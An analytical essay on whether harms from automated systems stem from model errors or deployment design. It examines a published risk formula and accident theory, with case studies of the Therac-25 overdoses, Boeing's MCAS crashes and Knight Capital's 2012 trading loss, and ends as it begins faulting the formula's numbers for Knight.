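# Whether AI incidents stem from model errors or from deployment design

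## What counts as a model error and what counts as a deployment failure

An AI incident is an event in which an AI or other automated system causes harm or nearly causes it. Hospitals, airlines, trading firms and social media companies have all had them. Afterwards, people tend to disagree about whether to blame the system's wrong answer or how the system was deployed, which let the answer take effect before anyone could stop it. A company that blames the answer will spend its money on a more accurate system, while a company that blames the deployment will hire reviewers or build in limits.

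A hypothetical lender uses a model to estimate, from past loans, how likely an applicant is to repay. The model gives a reliable borrower a score that is far too low. In one version, the lender's software immediately emails a refusal. In another, a clerk gets the score, reads the file, sees that the model counted a year of parental leave as unemployment, and approves the loan.

The score is the output, meaning whatever a system produces before anyone or anything acts on it. The refusal is the action, the step that changes something in the world. The clerk is a check, which is anything between the output and the action, or soon after the action, that can stop or reverse it. A wrong output is a system failure whether it comes from a model, ordinary code, a sensor or a mistyped input. It is a model error only when it comes from the predictive model itself, trained or hand-written. If a typist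 had dropped a zero from the applicant's salary, the score would have been just as wrong, but the failure would not have been a model error. Deployment design is the set of choices about where an output goes, who or what can stop it, how fast it takes effect and how much it can affect. The lender has the same model and the same model error in both versions, but the deployment design and the outcome for the applicant differ.

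### The deployment thesis as a formula

Srivastava and Sah (February 2026) make an unusually explicit case for blaming deployment in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*. They argue that harm often comes less from inaccuracy than from failures that execute automatically without enough control. Their examples are trading, diagnostic software that acts without a clinician's review, self-driving cars whose sensor faults reach the controls with no fallback, and content moderation software that removes or amplifies posts in bulk with no human checkpoint. The list is more a set of citations than a body of evidence. Its medical entry is a 2019 paper by Obermeyer and colleagues on racial bias in an algorithm for managing patients' care, which can be read at least as easily as a case of a model predicting the wrong thing.

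What Srivastava and Sah add to the claim is some algebra. Consider one decision, which may or may not end in harm. Write H for harm, F for a system failure, S for the severity of the loss, and A for the level of automation on a scale from 0 to 1. P stands for a probability and E for an average over many such decisions. The expected loss then splits according to whether harm occurs:

E[loss] = E[loss given H] × P(H) + E[loss given no H] × P(no H)

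Where there is no harm there is no loss, so the last term is zero. The average loss given harm is just the average severity, which leaves:

E[loss] = E[S given H] × P(H)

The probability of harm splits in the same way, according to whether the system failed:

P(H) = P(H given F, A) × P(F) + P(H given no F, A) × P(no F)

Srivastava and Sah assume that harm never happens without a failure. That removes the last term again, and substituting what remains into the line before gives their result:

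expected loss = P(F) × P(H given F, A) × E[S given H]

P(F) is the failure rate, which developers lower by improving and testing the model. The middle factor is the propagation probability, the chance that a failure leads to harm. Srivastava and Sah show that it equals the chance that a failed output gets executed, provided that every executed failure does harm. This assumption is strong, since the lender might have refused the applicant anyway for a better reason. But it lets a company replace a quantity that is hard to observe with one it can measure, for instance by timing how long staff take to notice a fault and halt the system.

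The proof's other assumption is that the failure rate does not depend on the level of automation. The product holds without this assumption for any one fixed setup. It matters when someone wants to change the automation while holding the failure rate constant, which is the formula's main use. Srivastava and Sah acknowledge that the assumption could fail. A company might test a highly automated system more strictly, or the system might handle so many more decisions that it runs into more unusual cases. In the case they analyse at length, the trading firm Knight Capital's 2012 loss, they suspect that automation discouraged testing.

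There is also some evidence that a model's accuracy depends partly on how it is deployed. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) tested language models on multiple-choice radiology questions. The conditions in which a model answered, such as whether it had good evidence to read, accounted for more of the variation in accuracy and in high-risk errors than the model's family did. The best condition was an upper limit rather than a realistic setup, because the people who wrote the evidence knew the right answers. Still, choosing what a model reads is a deployment decision that changes the failure rate itself. It affects the output before it is produced, whereas a clerk checks the output afterward, and a loose use of the word "deployment" obscures this difference.

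Srivastava and Sah propose a framework and leave empirical testing to later work. They say a test would need more than 500 incidents, including at least 75 from systems with little automation, experts to grade how automated each system was, and a count of all the deployments from which the incidents came.

### What the formula does with a lender

Their own numerical illustration is a credit business that decides 1,000 applications a month. The system fails on 3% of them. A failure that turns into harm costs $50,000 on average in fines, legal costs and damaged reputation. With a fully automated pipeline and hardly any human oversight, 85% of failures go through to execution:

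0.03 × 0.85 × $50,000 = $1,275 per decision

Now the lender has people review every approval above $10,000. The reviewers catch 85% of failures, so 15% go through:

0.03 × 0.15 × $50,000 = $225 per decision

Expected harmful incidents fall from 25.5 to 4.5 a month, and the expected monthly loss falls from $1,275,000 to $225,000. If the reviewers cost $100,000 a month, the lender is still $950,000 a month better off.

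Srivastava and Sah call the example stylised, and its result depends a good deal on reviewers catching 85% of failures. If they caught only 40%, the expected loss would be $900 per decision. The reviewers also look only at approvals, which is a little odd because they would never see a reliable borrower whom the model wrongly turned down.

The lender could get to the same $225 with no reviewers at all. Leave the propagation probability at 85% and solve for the failure rate:

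P(F) = $225 ÷ (0.85 × $50,000) ≈ 0.0053

So cutting the model's failure rate from 3% of applications to about 0.53% reduces the lender's loss as much as the whole review department does. The formula multiplies three factors, and dividing any of them by 5.67 divides the loss by 5.67. A cap on loan size might achieve the same reduction by lowering severity, so deployment design can affect two of the three factors. The algebra therefore cannot show that deployment matters more than accuracy. Showing that would require facts the formula doesn't supply about how high propagation probabilities are in real systems and what it costs to lower them.

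### The accident theory behind it

The idea that an accident takes more than a broken part is much older than machine learning. The sociologist Charles Perrow based his version on the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, where much of a Pennsylvania nuclear reactor's core melted. His book *Normal Accidents*, first published in 1984, sorts technologies by two properties. In a complex system, parts interact in ways that designers and operators cannot foresee. In a tightly coupled system, a process must run to completion within a certain time once it has begun, according to PSNet's *Normal Accidents*, a US health agency's summary of the book. When a system has both properties, small failures can combine and spread before anybody understands them. Four failures combined at Three Mile Island, according to the encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal*. Three had happened before, and the plant would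 have easily handled any of the four if it had occurred alone.

In these terms, the lender's instant email couples the refusal tightly to the score, and sending the case to a clerk couples them more loosely. But Perrow is hard to cite in support of playing down faulty parts, because the same entry describes accidents from unforeseen interaction as rare, and accidents from component failure as vastly more frequent and preventable. He also distrusted added safeguards, because each one makes a system more complex and may create new kinds of accident. At Chernobyl, tests of a new safety system helped to cause the meltdown.

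In *Human error*, written for doctors about people's mistakes rather than machines', the psychologist James Reason (2000) compared a system's defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Alarms, automatic shutdowns, trained staff and written procedures are each a slice, and each slice has holes that keep opening, closing and moving. Harm gets through when the holes in many slices briefly line up. Some holes come from what he called active failures, the slips and violations of people in direct contact with the patient or the machine. Others come from latent conditions, which are the effects of earlier decisions by designers and managers, such as thin staffing or an alarm that nobody trusts, and can lie dormant for years. According to Reason, nearly all adverse events involve both.

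The lender's wrong score is analogous to Reason's active failure, and the decision some years ago to do without clerks is analogous to his latent condition. Reason advises both making dangerous errors less frequent and, since that will never wholly work, building systems that tolerate errors and contain the damage. These aims correspond fairly closely to lowering the failure rate and the propagation probability.

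*A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (Leveson, 2004) treats accidents as failures of control, which happen when nothing in the design or the organisation keeps the parts and their interactions within safe bounds. On this view an accident can happen without any part failing. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, gives the example of a chemical reactor in England where a computer controlled the flow of catalyst and cooling water. The programmers had instructions that if any fault occurred in the plant, the computer should leave every control as it was and sound an alarm. One day a sensor reported low oil in a gearbox. By coincidence, the catalyst had just gone in and the flow of cooling water had only begun to increase. The computer sounded the alarm and froze the controls, so the water stayed at a trickle. The reactor overheated, a relief valve opened, and the contents escaped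 into the atmosphere.

Every component, software included, worked as specified. If "failure" means a departure from specification, the reactor case is a counterexample to the assumption that harm never happens without a failure, and Srivastava and Sah should have kept the term they struck out of their derivation. They could reply that holding the cooling water down was plainly the wrong command for a reactor full of catalyst, and therefore a system failure. That would keep the formula valid, but a developer could then no longer measure the failure rate by comparing a component with its requirements. Car engineers have met the same difficulty with driver assistance and autonomy. As McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) explain in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, these engineers now treat the "safety of the intended function", meaning whether a system is safe when it does exactly what its designers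 meant it to do, as a subject in itself.

### Whether a model can be safe by itself

Leveson also argues that an engineer can learn how reliable a valve is by testing it alone, but can't meaningfully call it safe without knowing what plant it is in. In 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made much the same claim about AI models in an essay, *AI safety is not a model property*, whose title became a slogan for it.

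Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing, the use of deceptive emails to steal passwords or money. A phishing email may contain only a notice that a deadline is near and a request to open a link. Only the linked page is malicious, and the model that wrote the email never receives it. To make a model refuse to write all phishing emails, its developer would have to make it refuse to write any emails. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences belong mostly outside the model, in email scanners and lists of blocked addresses.

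They say that this argument is about misuse. They think it applies "less strongly" to accidents, and they refer readers to other people's work on those. They set aside the harm from relying too much on flawed legal or medical advice, but grant that it makes sense to study models to understand that harm, and they mention an investigation in which most models often answered questions about an election incorrectly. Even within misuse they allow exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. The lender's bad score is much closer to the flawed advice than to the phishing email. Someone who quotes the title in support of the deployment thesis is claiming more than the essay supports.

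O'Keefe, who writes on AI and law, replied on 2 May 2024 with *AI safety is sometimes a model property*. He argues that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model and sometimes on the surrounding system or the context of use. He also says that it takes skill to tell which, and that blanket statements ruling out either are unhelpful.

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor do not call work on models useless and O'Keefe does not claim that such work is enough. They are also partly answering different questions. The first is whether anyone can judge safety by looking at the model alone, and the case for considering context is strong. Participants in a US National Science Foundation workshop reached a consensus that context is needed, and *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) gives the example of a robot that spills water, which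 matters less in a laboratory than in the home of someone who needs care. The second question is where the best repair lies, and that may still be in the model. Similarly, an engineer who cannot call a valve safe in isolation may still find, after a plant floods, that the best repair is a better valve.

The distinction matters for regulation. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) objects that AI developers' safety frameworks, and the laws that build on them, cover the model and its perimeter, so a company could fully comply with a framework while the system in use remained unsafe. This is a fair objection about what such frameworks can certify, but it does not establish what causes most of the harm.

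### Two questions to ask of an incident

Looking for an accident's root cause does not settle the matter either. According to Leveson, the choice of root cause depends on where the investigator stops working backwards. She adds that the links investigators draw between events are subjective even when nobody disputes the events. Her example is the 1995 crash of an American Airlines jet near Cali, Colombia. The pilot had asked for clearance to approach by way of a radio beacon called Rozo, and he typed R into the flight management computer. R stood for Rozo on his chart, but in the computer it stood for a beacon near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards the mountains. An investigator could attribute the crash to the crew's failure to verify the entry, the mismatch between the codes on the chart and in the computer, a display that gave no sign that the chosen beacon was not the nearest, the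 airline's failure to warn its pilots about duplicate codes, or the lack of an international standard for the databases. Leveson argues that each of these fully explains the sequence of events, and that picking one may reveal more about the investigator than about the crash.

Two narrower questions are easier to answer: would a correct output alone have prevented the harm, and would a working check alone have prevented it? "Correct" must mean right for the situation, not just consistent with the specification. Otherwise, the reactor in England would count as having had a correct output all along.

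Lawyers call this kind of question a but-for test. The Ninth Circuit's *10.3 Civil Rights—Title VII—Disparate Treatment—“Because of” Defined* (2022), a model instruction for American juries in discrimination cases, describes the method as changing one thing at a time and seeing whether the outcome changes. It also explains that an outcome can have more than one but-for cause. For example, a collision may happen only because one driver ran a red light and the other turned without signalling, in which case each mistake is a but-for cause.

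The lender's case works the same way. The applicant would have got the loan if the score had been correct, even with the instant email in place, or if a clerk had read the file, even with the wrong score. The model error and the deployment design were therefore both but-for causes, because the harm required a wrong score and a process that turned it into a refusal without review. A but-for cause need not be the only cause or even the main one, so a split such as "60% model and 40% deployment" is meaningless under this test.

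The questions are informative only if they are about an output or a check that was feasible with the information and time available. Otherwise the answer is almost always yes, because a perfect forecast would prevent nearly any accident, and so would a reviewer who knew everything. The lender's clerk caught the error because the file showed the parental leave, and a clerk who saw only the score would have sent the refusal.

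## The Therac-25 and Boeing's MCAS: faults with no independent safeguard

Companies rarely run the same faulty software both with and without an independent safeguard. Two radiation therapy machines, the Therac-20 and the Therac-25, are the closest to an unplanned experiment of this kind.

The Therac-20 and Therac-25 are linear accelerators that destroy tumours with a beam of electrons or X-rays. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, built the Therac-20 with a French partner by adding a computer to a machine that hospitals had already used without one. The computer made the machine more convenient to use, and the older machine's hardware interlocks stayed in place. These are physical devices that block one step until some other condition holds, like the switch that stops a microwave oven from running with its door open. AECL then designed the Therac-25 alone, around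 the computer from the start, and replaced some of the interlocks with software.

Hospitals in the United States and Canada installed eleven Therac-25s. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports that these machines massively overdosed six patients between June 1985 and January 1987. Three died from the overdoses, including one who already had terminal cancer. A fourth died of her cancer within months. Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that nobody officially investigated the accidents, so she and Turner relied on lawsuits, letters and regulators' memos, and could learn little about how AECL wrote its software.

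### A correction typed too quickly

The Therac-25 had two modes. For shallow tumours, it fired electrons at the patient, and magnets spread the narrow beam over a safe area. For deeper tumours, it fired electrons at a target to make X-rays, which passed through a cone-shaped filter. The filter evened out the X-rays but absorbed many of them, so this mode needed about 100 times the beam current of electron mode. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path for each mode. The basic hazard of such a machine is firing the strong beam with the wrong equipment in its path.

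On 21 March 1986, at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, an experienced operator entered a prescription of 180 rads of electrons for a man's back. Leveson and Turner reconstruct what followed from AECL's own description of the code:

1. The operator typed "x" for X-ray out of habit, because most treatments used X-rays. The software looked up the beam settings for X-rays and began to set a series of magnets, which took about eight seconds.
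2. Within those eight seconds she reached the bottom of the screen, saw her mistake, moved the cursor back up, changed the "x" to an "e" and returned to the bottom.
3. The software was supposed to look for edits while it set the magnets. It looked only while a certain flag was on, and a programming mistake turned the flag off after the first magnet. It therefore missed her edit and kept the X-ray settings.
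4. Another part of the program, running at the same time, did read the edit, and it moved the turntable to the electron position.
5. The software then tested whether she had finished typing. The variable it used recorded only that the cursor had reached the bottom of the screen at some point, so the test passed. No part of the program compared the turntable's position with the beam settings.

Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on the timing of processes that run at the same time. The screen showed the corrected prescription and "beam ready". She turned the beam on, and it fired at X-ray strength with no target or filter in its path. Later simulations put the dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads, delivered in under a second to a spot about a centimetre across.

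The machine then stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the operator's manual did not explain. It also reported a dose of 6 units instead of the 202 she had requested, because the beam was so strong that it overloaded the detectors. The software treated the event as a pause, which an operator could clear by pressing "P" to proceed. A check that the operator can dismiss is a soft warning. At another clinic, a therapist reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days, and the Tyler operator was used to them too. She pressed "P", and the beam hit the man again as he was getting up to find help. She could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken.

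AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day, failed to reproduce the fault and reportedly said that an overdose was impossible. The centre put the machine back into service on 7 April. Four days later, the same operator made the same correction for another patient, who died three weeks afterwards. The centre's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with her, repeating her keystrokes until "Malfunction 54" appeared. The fault occurred only when someone edited quickly, and Hager had to practise before he could type fast enough to trigger it.

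### The same fault in the Therac-20

AECL had borrowed some of the Therac-20's routines for the Therac-25's electron mode. After the Tyler accidents, Frank Borger, a physicist at a radiation therapy centre in Chicago, wondered whether his Therac-20 had the same bug. He had noticed that its fuses and breakers tripped whenever a new class of students began to use it, sometimes three times a week, and then stopped tripping for months. New students edited prescriptions in odd ways, and Borger found that particular sequences of edits blew the fuses. He traced the blown fuses to the bug that had killed the two men in Tyler.

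On the Therac-20, separate protective circuits monitored how the electron beam was spread and kept the beam from turning on when something was wrong. These circuits are a hard limit, an automatic check that the operator cannot dismiss. They reduced a lethal fault to what Leveson and Turner call "just a nuisance".

In Srivastava and Sah's formula, the students raised the failure rate, while the circuits kept the propagation probability for this fault near zero, compared with close to one on the Therac-25. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, since the two machines generated their beams differently and separate teams had adapted the software. Nobody counted how often the fault occurred on either machine. But the case doesn't depend on comparing injury rates, because Borger could see that when the edit triggered the bug, the fuse blew and no beam came on.

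The Therac-20's protective circuits also hid the bug. Fuses had been blowing on the Chicago centre's machine ever since the centre acquired it, but nobody had traced the problem to the software before the Tyler accidents. AECL's quality assurance manager apparently did not know that the Therac-25 contained Therac-20 routines. So AECL put code with a clean injury record into a machine that lacked the hardware that had prevented injuries. Leveson and Turner conclude that reusing software modules does not guarantee safety in the new system.

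### One bug after another

AECL's first remedy was a letter telling clinics to remove the cap from the up-arrow key and hold the switch beneath it open with electrical tape. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected that the letter described neither the defect nor the hazard, declared the machine defective, and demanded a plan to correct it. AECL and the FDA were still exchanging drafts of the plan when another patient received an overdose in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987.

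The cause was a different bug. While the machine waited for setup to finish, the software ran a test routine several hundred times, adding one to a counter on each pass. The program checked the turntable only if the counter was not zero. The counter was a single byte, which cannot hold a number above 255, so on every 256th pass it rolled over to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator had left the turntable in a third position, used for aiming, where a mirror sits in the beam's path and the beam should never fire. He happened to press the "set" button just as the counter rolled over. A patient due to receive 86 rads may have received between 8,000 and 10,000.

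AECL's fix for the counter was trivial: set it to a fixed number instead of adding one. By then the FDA no longer thought that fixes of this sort were enough. An internal memo doubted that the agency could ever find every way the software might fail. In February 1987 the FDA had AECL recommend that clinics stop routine treatment with the machine, and it required a hardware interlock on the turntable. The final plan, in July, corrected both known bugs and made more than twenty other software changes. It also included:

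- an independent circuit to shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse
- a sensor to show operators the turntable's exact position
- an interlock to ensure that the target and filter were in place in X-ray mode
- a full stop, with no "P" key, after any fault related to dose.

AECL had received some of this advice earlier. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, it blamed a faulty switch, although it could not reproduce the failure. It modified the switch and claimed to have made the system at least 100,000 times safer. A consultant and then Canada's radiation regulator asked for an independent device to verify the turntable's position, but AECL did not install one. When a patient in Yakima developed strange burns that winter, a year before the second accident there, the hospital ruled out an overdose partly because it believed AECL's safety claim.

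Leveson and Turner warn against attributing the accidents to a single cause. The contributing factors they list include the missing interlocks, poor software engineering, poorly supported risk estimates, and managers' failure to follow up reports of injuries. One early analysis excluded programming errors and put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in a hundred billion. Leveson and Turner argue that if the software were the cause, the only remedies would be to make it perfect or not use it. They also criticize fixing one bug at a time, because "There is always another software bug." *The Therac-25*, Leveson's follow-up thirty years later, reports that engineers still often replace hardware interlocks with software.

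### An aircraft that relied on one sensor

Leveson and Turner thought the Therac-25 was unusual because its programmers had made coding errors. They wrote that in most computer-related accidents, the software does what its designers specified, but the requirements are wrong. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) on the Boeing 737 MAX is an example of faulty requirements.

The 737 MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, mounted higher and farther forward. Near a stall and in some hard manoeuvres, they make the pilot's control column feel lighter than US rules allow, according to the US aviation regulator's *Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX* (FAA, 2020). Boeing added MCAS to restore the feel. When the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, was too high, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. It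 worked only with the flaps up and the autopilot off. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side, but a high reading from just one of them was enough to activate MCAS.

A pilot could interrupt MCAS with a switch on the control wheel. But releasing the switch reset the system, and if the sensor still gave a high reading five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again. Each command moved the stabiliser by another increment, regardless of how far it had already moved.

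On 28 October 2018, mechanics replaced the left sensor on a 737 MAX belonging to the Indonesian airline Lion Air. An earlier repair had left the replacement with an error of 21 degrees, and nobody detected it during installation. The next morning the aircraft took off from Jakarta with 189 people on board. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport accident investigators, describes how the captain repeatedly brought the nose back up after MCAS had forced it down. He then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too small. The first officer was eventually pulling on the column with 103 pounds of force while the aircraft descended. Everyone on board died. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after similar false readings, killing 157 people and bringing the total death toll to 346.

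### Pilots as the safeguard

Boeing expected the crew to act as the check on MCAS. Its safety assessment followed FAA guidance in assuming that pilots would respond to a malfunction within three seconds. According to NDTV's *Indonesia's Lion Air Crash Report Recommends Redesign, Better Pilot Training*, the crew that crashed and the crew that had flown the same aircraft the evening before each took about eight. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees a second, so it would have moved it about 0.8 degrees in three seconds and about 2.2 degrees in eight, close to the 2.5-degree maximum for one command.

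Boeing had also classed an unintended MCAS movement as a "Major" failure, a category that did not require more rigorous analysis, according to investigators' findings quoted by the aviation site AirInsight. AirlineRatings reports that, because of this rating, Boeing did not test the full 2.5-degree movement or repeated false activations in a simulator. KNKT found that neither the flight manual nor the crew's training mentioned MCAS. An alert for disagreement between the two sensors worked only on aircraft with an optional gauge, which Lion Air had not chosen.

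The evening flight was another natural comparison, with the same aircraft and bad sensor but different people. That crew used the cutout switches to turn off the electric motor that moves the stabiliser, trimmed the aircraft by hand and landed safely in Jakarta. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit helped by warning them that the aircraft was diving. The captain's log entry left out the false stall warning and the use of the cutout switches, so neither the mechanics nor the next crew learned how the crew had saved the flight.

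After the Lion Air crash, the FAA inferred from the evening flight that an average crew could handle the failure with existing procedures. One success with an extra pilot present is weak evidence for that. In its emergency order of 7 November 2018, the agency told crews to follow a revised procedure but left MCAS unchanged. It grounded the aircraft after the Ethiopian crash four months later.

The redesign, which the FAA approved in November 2020, took most of the burden off the pilots. MCAS now compares the readings from the two sensors and does not activate if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It can push the nose down only once each time the angle of attack rises. It also cannot move the stabiliser so far that pilots could not control the aircraft with the column alone. The FAA required that safety after a stabiliser failure no longer depend on how quickly the crew carried out an emergency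 procedure.

### Output or check?

For the two Tyler patients, the answer to both counterfactual questions is yes. The software would have set the beam for electrons if it had registered the edit, and even with the software fault, a fuse would have blown if the machine had had the Therac-20's circuits. This hardware check was clearly feasible, since AECL had already sold machines with it.

Either a correct output or an independent check would also have prevented the second Yakima overdose, but the check would have worked without anyone first finding the counter bug. AECL's quality assurance manager said that the changes planned after Tyler, which the company had not yet installed, would have prevented this accident. He had an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible because a circuit that cuts off an excessive pulse works regardless of what made the pulse excessive. The same argument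 applies to the three earliest overdoses, for which nobody established the exact fault.

On the Lion Air flight, MCAS would have stayed idle if the left sensor had been accurate or if its reading had been compared with the right sensor's, since the two differed by 21 degrees before takeoff. That comparison counts as a check if the output is the sensor's reading, but if the output is MCAS's command to the stabiliser, it could be argued that the redesign simply made the output correct. The limit on MCAS's authority is easier to classify because it doesn't correct a wrong command and only keeps it from overpowering the pilots. The same conclusions probably apply to the Ethiopian flight, though the FAA was relying on preliminary and interim reports about it.

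Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX* puts more weight on the software. It argues that a single mistake, the rule that reset MCAS after each pilot correction, turned a pilot aid into a serious hazard, and that a small change to the code would have made a false activation harmless. This is consistent with faults in both the software and the deployment design, though the easiest repair may be in the software.

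Neither machine contained a learned model, which limits how well the lesson applies to AI. A programmer who finds a faulty counter can fix it permanently, whereas a model that predicts loan repayments will always get some of them wrong. Checks therefore seem more valuable for models, but they are also harder to build. Engineers can check whether a turntable is in position or whether two sensors on an aircraft roughly agree, but a lender has no second instrument that measures whether an applicant will repay.

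An interlock also needs a safe state. The Therac-20's interlocks could keep the beam from firing, and the patient could come back another day. The redesigned MCAS can switch itself off because, as Leeham News points out, pilots do not need it to fly the aircraft. A driverless car in moving traffic has no such simple safe state, since stopping suddenly may cause a collision.

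## Knight Capital, 2012: trading software with no automatic stop

A trading system has a simpler safe state than a car in traffic, because it can stop sending orders. Stopping may annoy customers and leave the firm with shares it meant to sell, but a broker can usually tolerate that for an hour. On 1 August 2012, the American stockbroker Knight Capital had no automatic way to stop its order router. Its staff took about 45 minutes to stop it themselves, and the firm lost more than $460 million.

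The router followed fixed rules for splitting up orders and made no predictions. It failed because of faulty ordinary code and a mistake in installing it. This was a system failure but not a model error, which is a problem for anyone who cites the case as evidence about AI, as Srivastava and Sah do.

### Old code on the eighth server

Knight accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The fullest account of its failure is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order in which the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), settled its case against the firm. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

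The router, called SMARS, received "parent" orders from the rest of Knight's system and split them into smaller "child" orders, which it sent to exchanges. It once used a function called Power Peg, which sent child orders until a counter showed that exchanges had filled as many shares as the parent order called for. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. After this change, Power Peg would keep sending child orders even when the parent order was complete, if it was ever switched on again.

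In 2012, the New York Stock Exchange was about to start a programme for retail investors' orders, and Knight wrote new router code to take part. Knight meant the code to replace an old function called Power Peg, and it reused the flag, a yes-or-no setting on an order, that had once activated Power Peg. A "yes" sent the order to the new programme if the server had the new code, but still started Power Peg if it didn't. Knight began installing the code on 27 July, a few servers at a time, and a technician missed one of the eight. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the work, and none did.

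When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth sent child orders continuously. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the exchanges had filled the parent orders, but did not pass this information to the router. From 212 customer orders, the router generated more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes, or about 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies. In another 74, it had a short position of about $3.15 billion, meaning it had sold shares it did not own and would have to buy them back. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% and Knight accounted for more than half the trading.

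Exchanges can check trades afterward and cancel those that are clearly mistaken. The New York exchange reviewed trading in 148 stocks but cancelled trades in only six, according to The Trade, a trade publication. Knight had to close most of its positions at whatever price it could get. The next day, Knight Capital Group (2012) put the loss at about $440 million, the figure Srivastava and Sah use. *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss* (Wagner, 2012) gives the firm's later figure of $461.1 million. A consortium of investors rescued Knight with $400 million, according to *Trading plummets at Knight Capital* (Gandel, 2012).

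### Checks that could not stop an order

Knight screened orders for errors, but mostly before they reached the router, which turns one order into many. Knight had no adequate check on the orders the router sent out. The obvious check would have compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it, and even a crude version would have detected that 212 orders had become millions. Knight also limited how far an order's price could stray from the market price, but the limit did not cover orders for the opening auction that arrived before the market opened, including the 212.

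The unwanted shares piled up in an account for trades that Knight's systems could not match to an unfilled order. Knight had given this account a $2 million limit but had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order. The positions reached about $6.65 billion in 45 minutes, so at the average pace the account would have passed $2 million in about a second. Knight eventually lost about seven cents for each dollar of these positions. At that rate, a $2 million position would have cost it $140,000, and even a $200 million cutoff would have kept the loss near $14 million. Knight already knew how to build an automatic stop, because one of its trading groups had strategies that shut down automatically when they passed their profit-and-loss limits.

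To monitor positions across the firm, Knight relied on people watching a system called PMON. It displayed positions only after the trades had happened and sent no automatic alerts. It also did not show the position limits, so viewers had to know them already. In heavy trading it lagged and gave inaccurate reports. Senior staff saw a large position building up when the market opened, but the account holding it collected trades from several sources, and they could not quickly tell which one was responsible.

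Knight had an earlier opportunity to catch the problem. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent 97 emails to a group of staff before the market opened at 9:30. The emails mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. The recipients probably saw them as automated error messages of a kind they had learned to ignore, and the warning is easier to recognize in hindsight.

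Knight had no procedure for such an incident and no guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market, so its technologists looked for the fault while the router kept trading, although disconnecting it would have required no diagnosis. In one attempt at a fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, a reasonable guess because that code was the most recent change. This made things worse. Incoming orders still carried the flag, and without the new code the flag started Power Peg on those servers too.

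The Knight case is a problem for the idea that such systems fail for lack of human oversight. Knight's staff were watching, saw that something was wrong and had the power to intervene, but the firm had no automatic limit and no instruction to disconnect first and investigate afterwards.

### What the market access rule already required

Federal rules already required brokers to have the kind of limit Knight lacked. The SEC adopted its market access rule in November 2010, and brokers had to comply with most of it from July 2011. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) required controls reasonably designed to reject orders that would take the firm past a preset credit or capital limit, orders outside appropriate bounds on price or size, and orders that appeared to be duplicates.

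The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), which explained the rule, specified that these controls had to work automatically and before an order reached the exchange. Brokers also had to measure their exposure from the orders they had entered, without waiting for them to execute. In the SEC's example, a malfunctioning algorithm sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody notices for two minutes, it sends 120,000 orders worth $720 million. PMON could not meet this standard, however closely anyone watched it, because it relied on a person and showed only completed trades.

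According to the SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), a broker may rely on manual checks for an order that someone takes by telephone, writes on paper and trades by hand, but the checks must be automatic if any electronic system helps to execute the order.

Knight's compliance department had reviewed the firm's controls with business and technology staff and concluded that Knight satisfied the rule. The reviewers had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that each worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when a trading desk kept using test data after a weekend disaster drill and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that system but did not examine more broadly whether its controls could block erroneous orders. AECL had treated the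 Therac-25's bugs in much the same way. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

The answer to both counterfactual questions is yes. If the technician had copied the code to the eighth server, the router would have sent the right orders and Knight would have lost nothing. If the $2 million limit had blocked orders, Knight would have lost very little even with the fault.

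According to the SEC's order, a simple double-check of the installation could have averted the event. A second technician would have caught the mistake before the router produced any output, so the check would have lowered the failure rate, not the propagation probability. It therefore does not support the deployment explanation, even though programmers call installing new code "deployment". The double-check was probably the cheapest remedy available, but an automatic limit, like the interlocks missing from the Therac-25, has the advantage of working against faults nobody has found.

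### A failure probability of 0.98

Srivastava and Sah apply their formula, failure rate times propagation probability times severity, to Knight's loss:

$440 million ≈ P(F) × 0.9 × $500 million

They solve this for the failure rate and get about 0.98 "per deployment event", which they call near-certain failure. Every number in the calculation is flawed.

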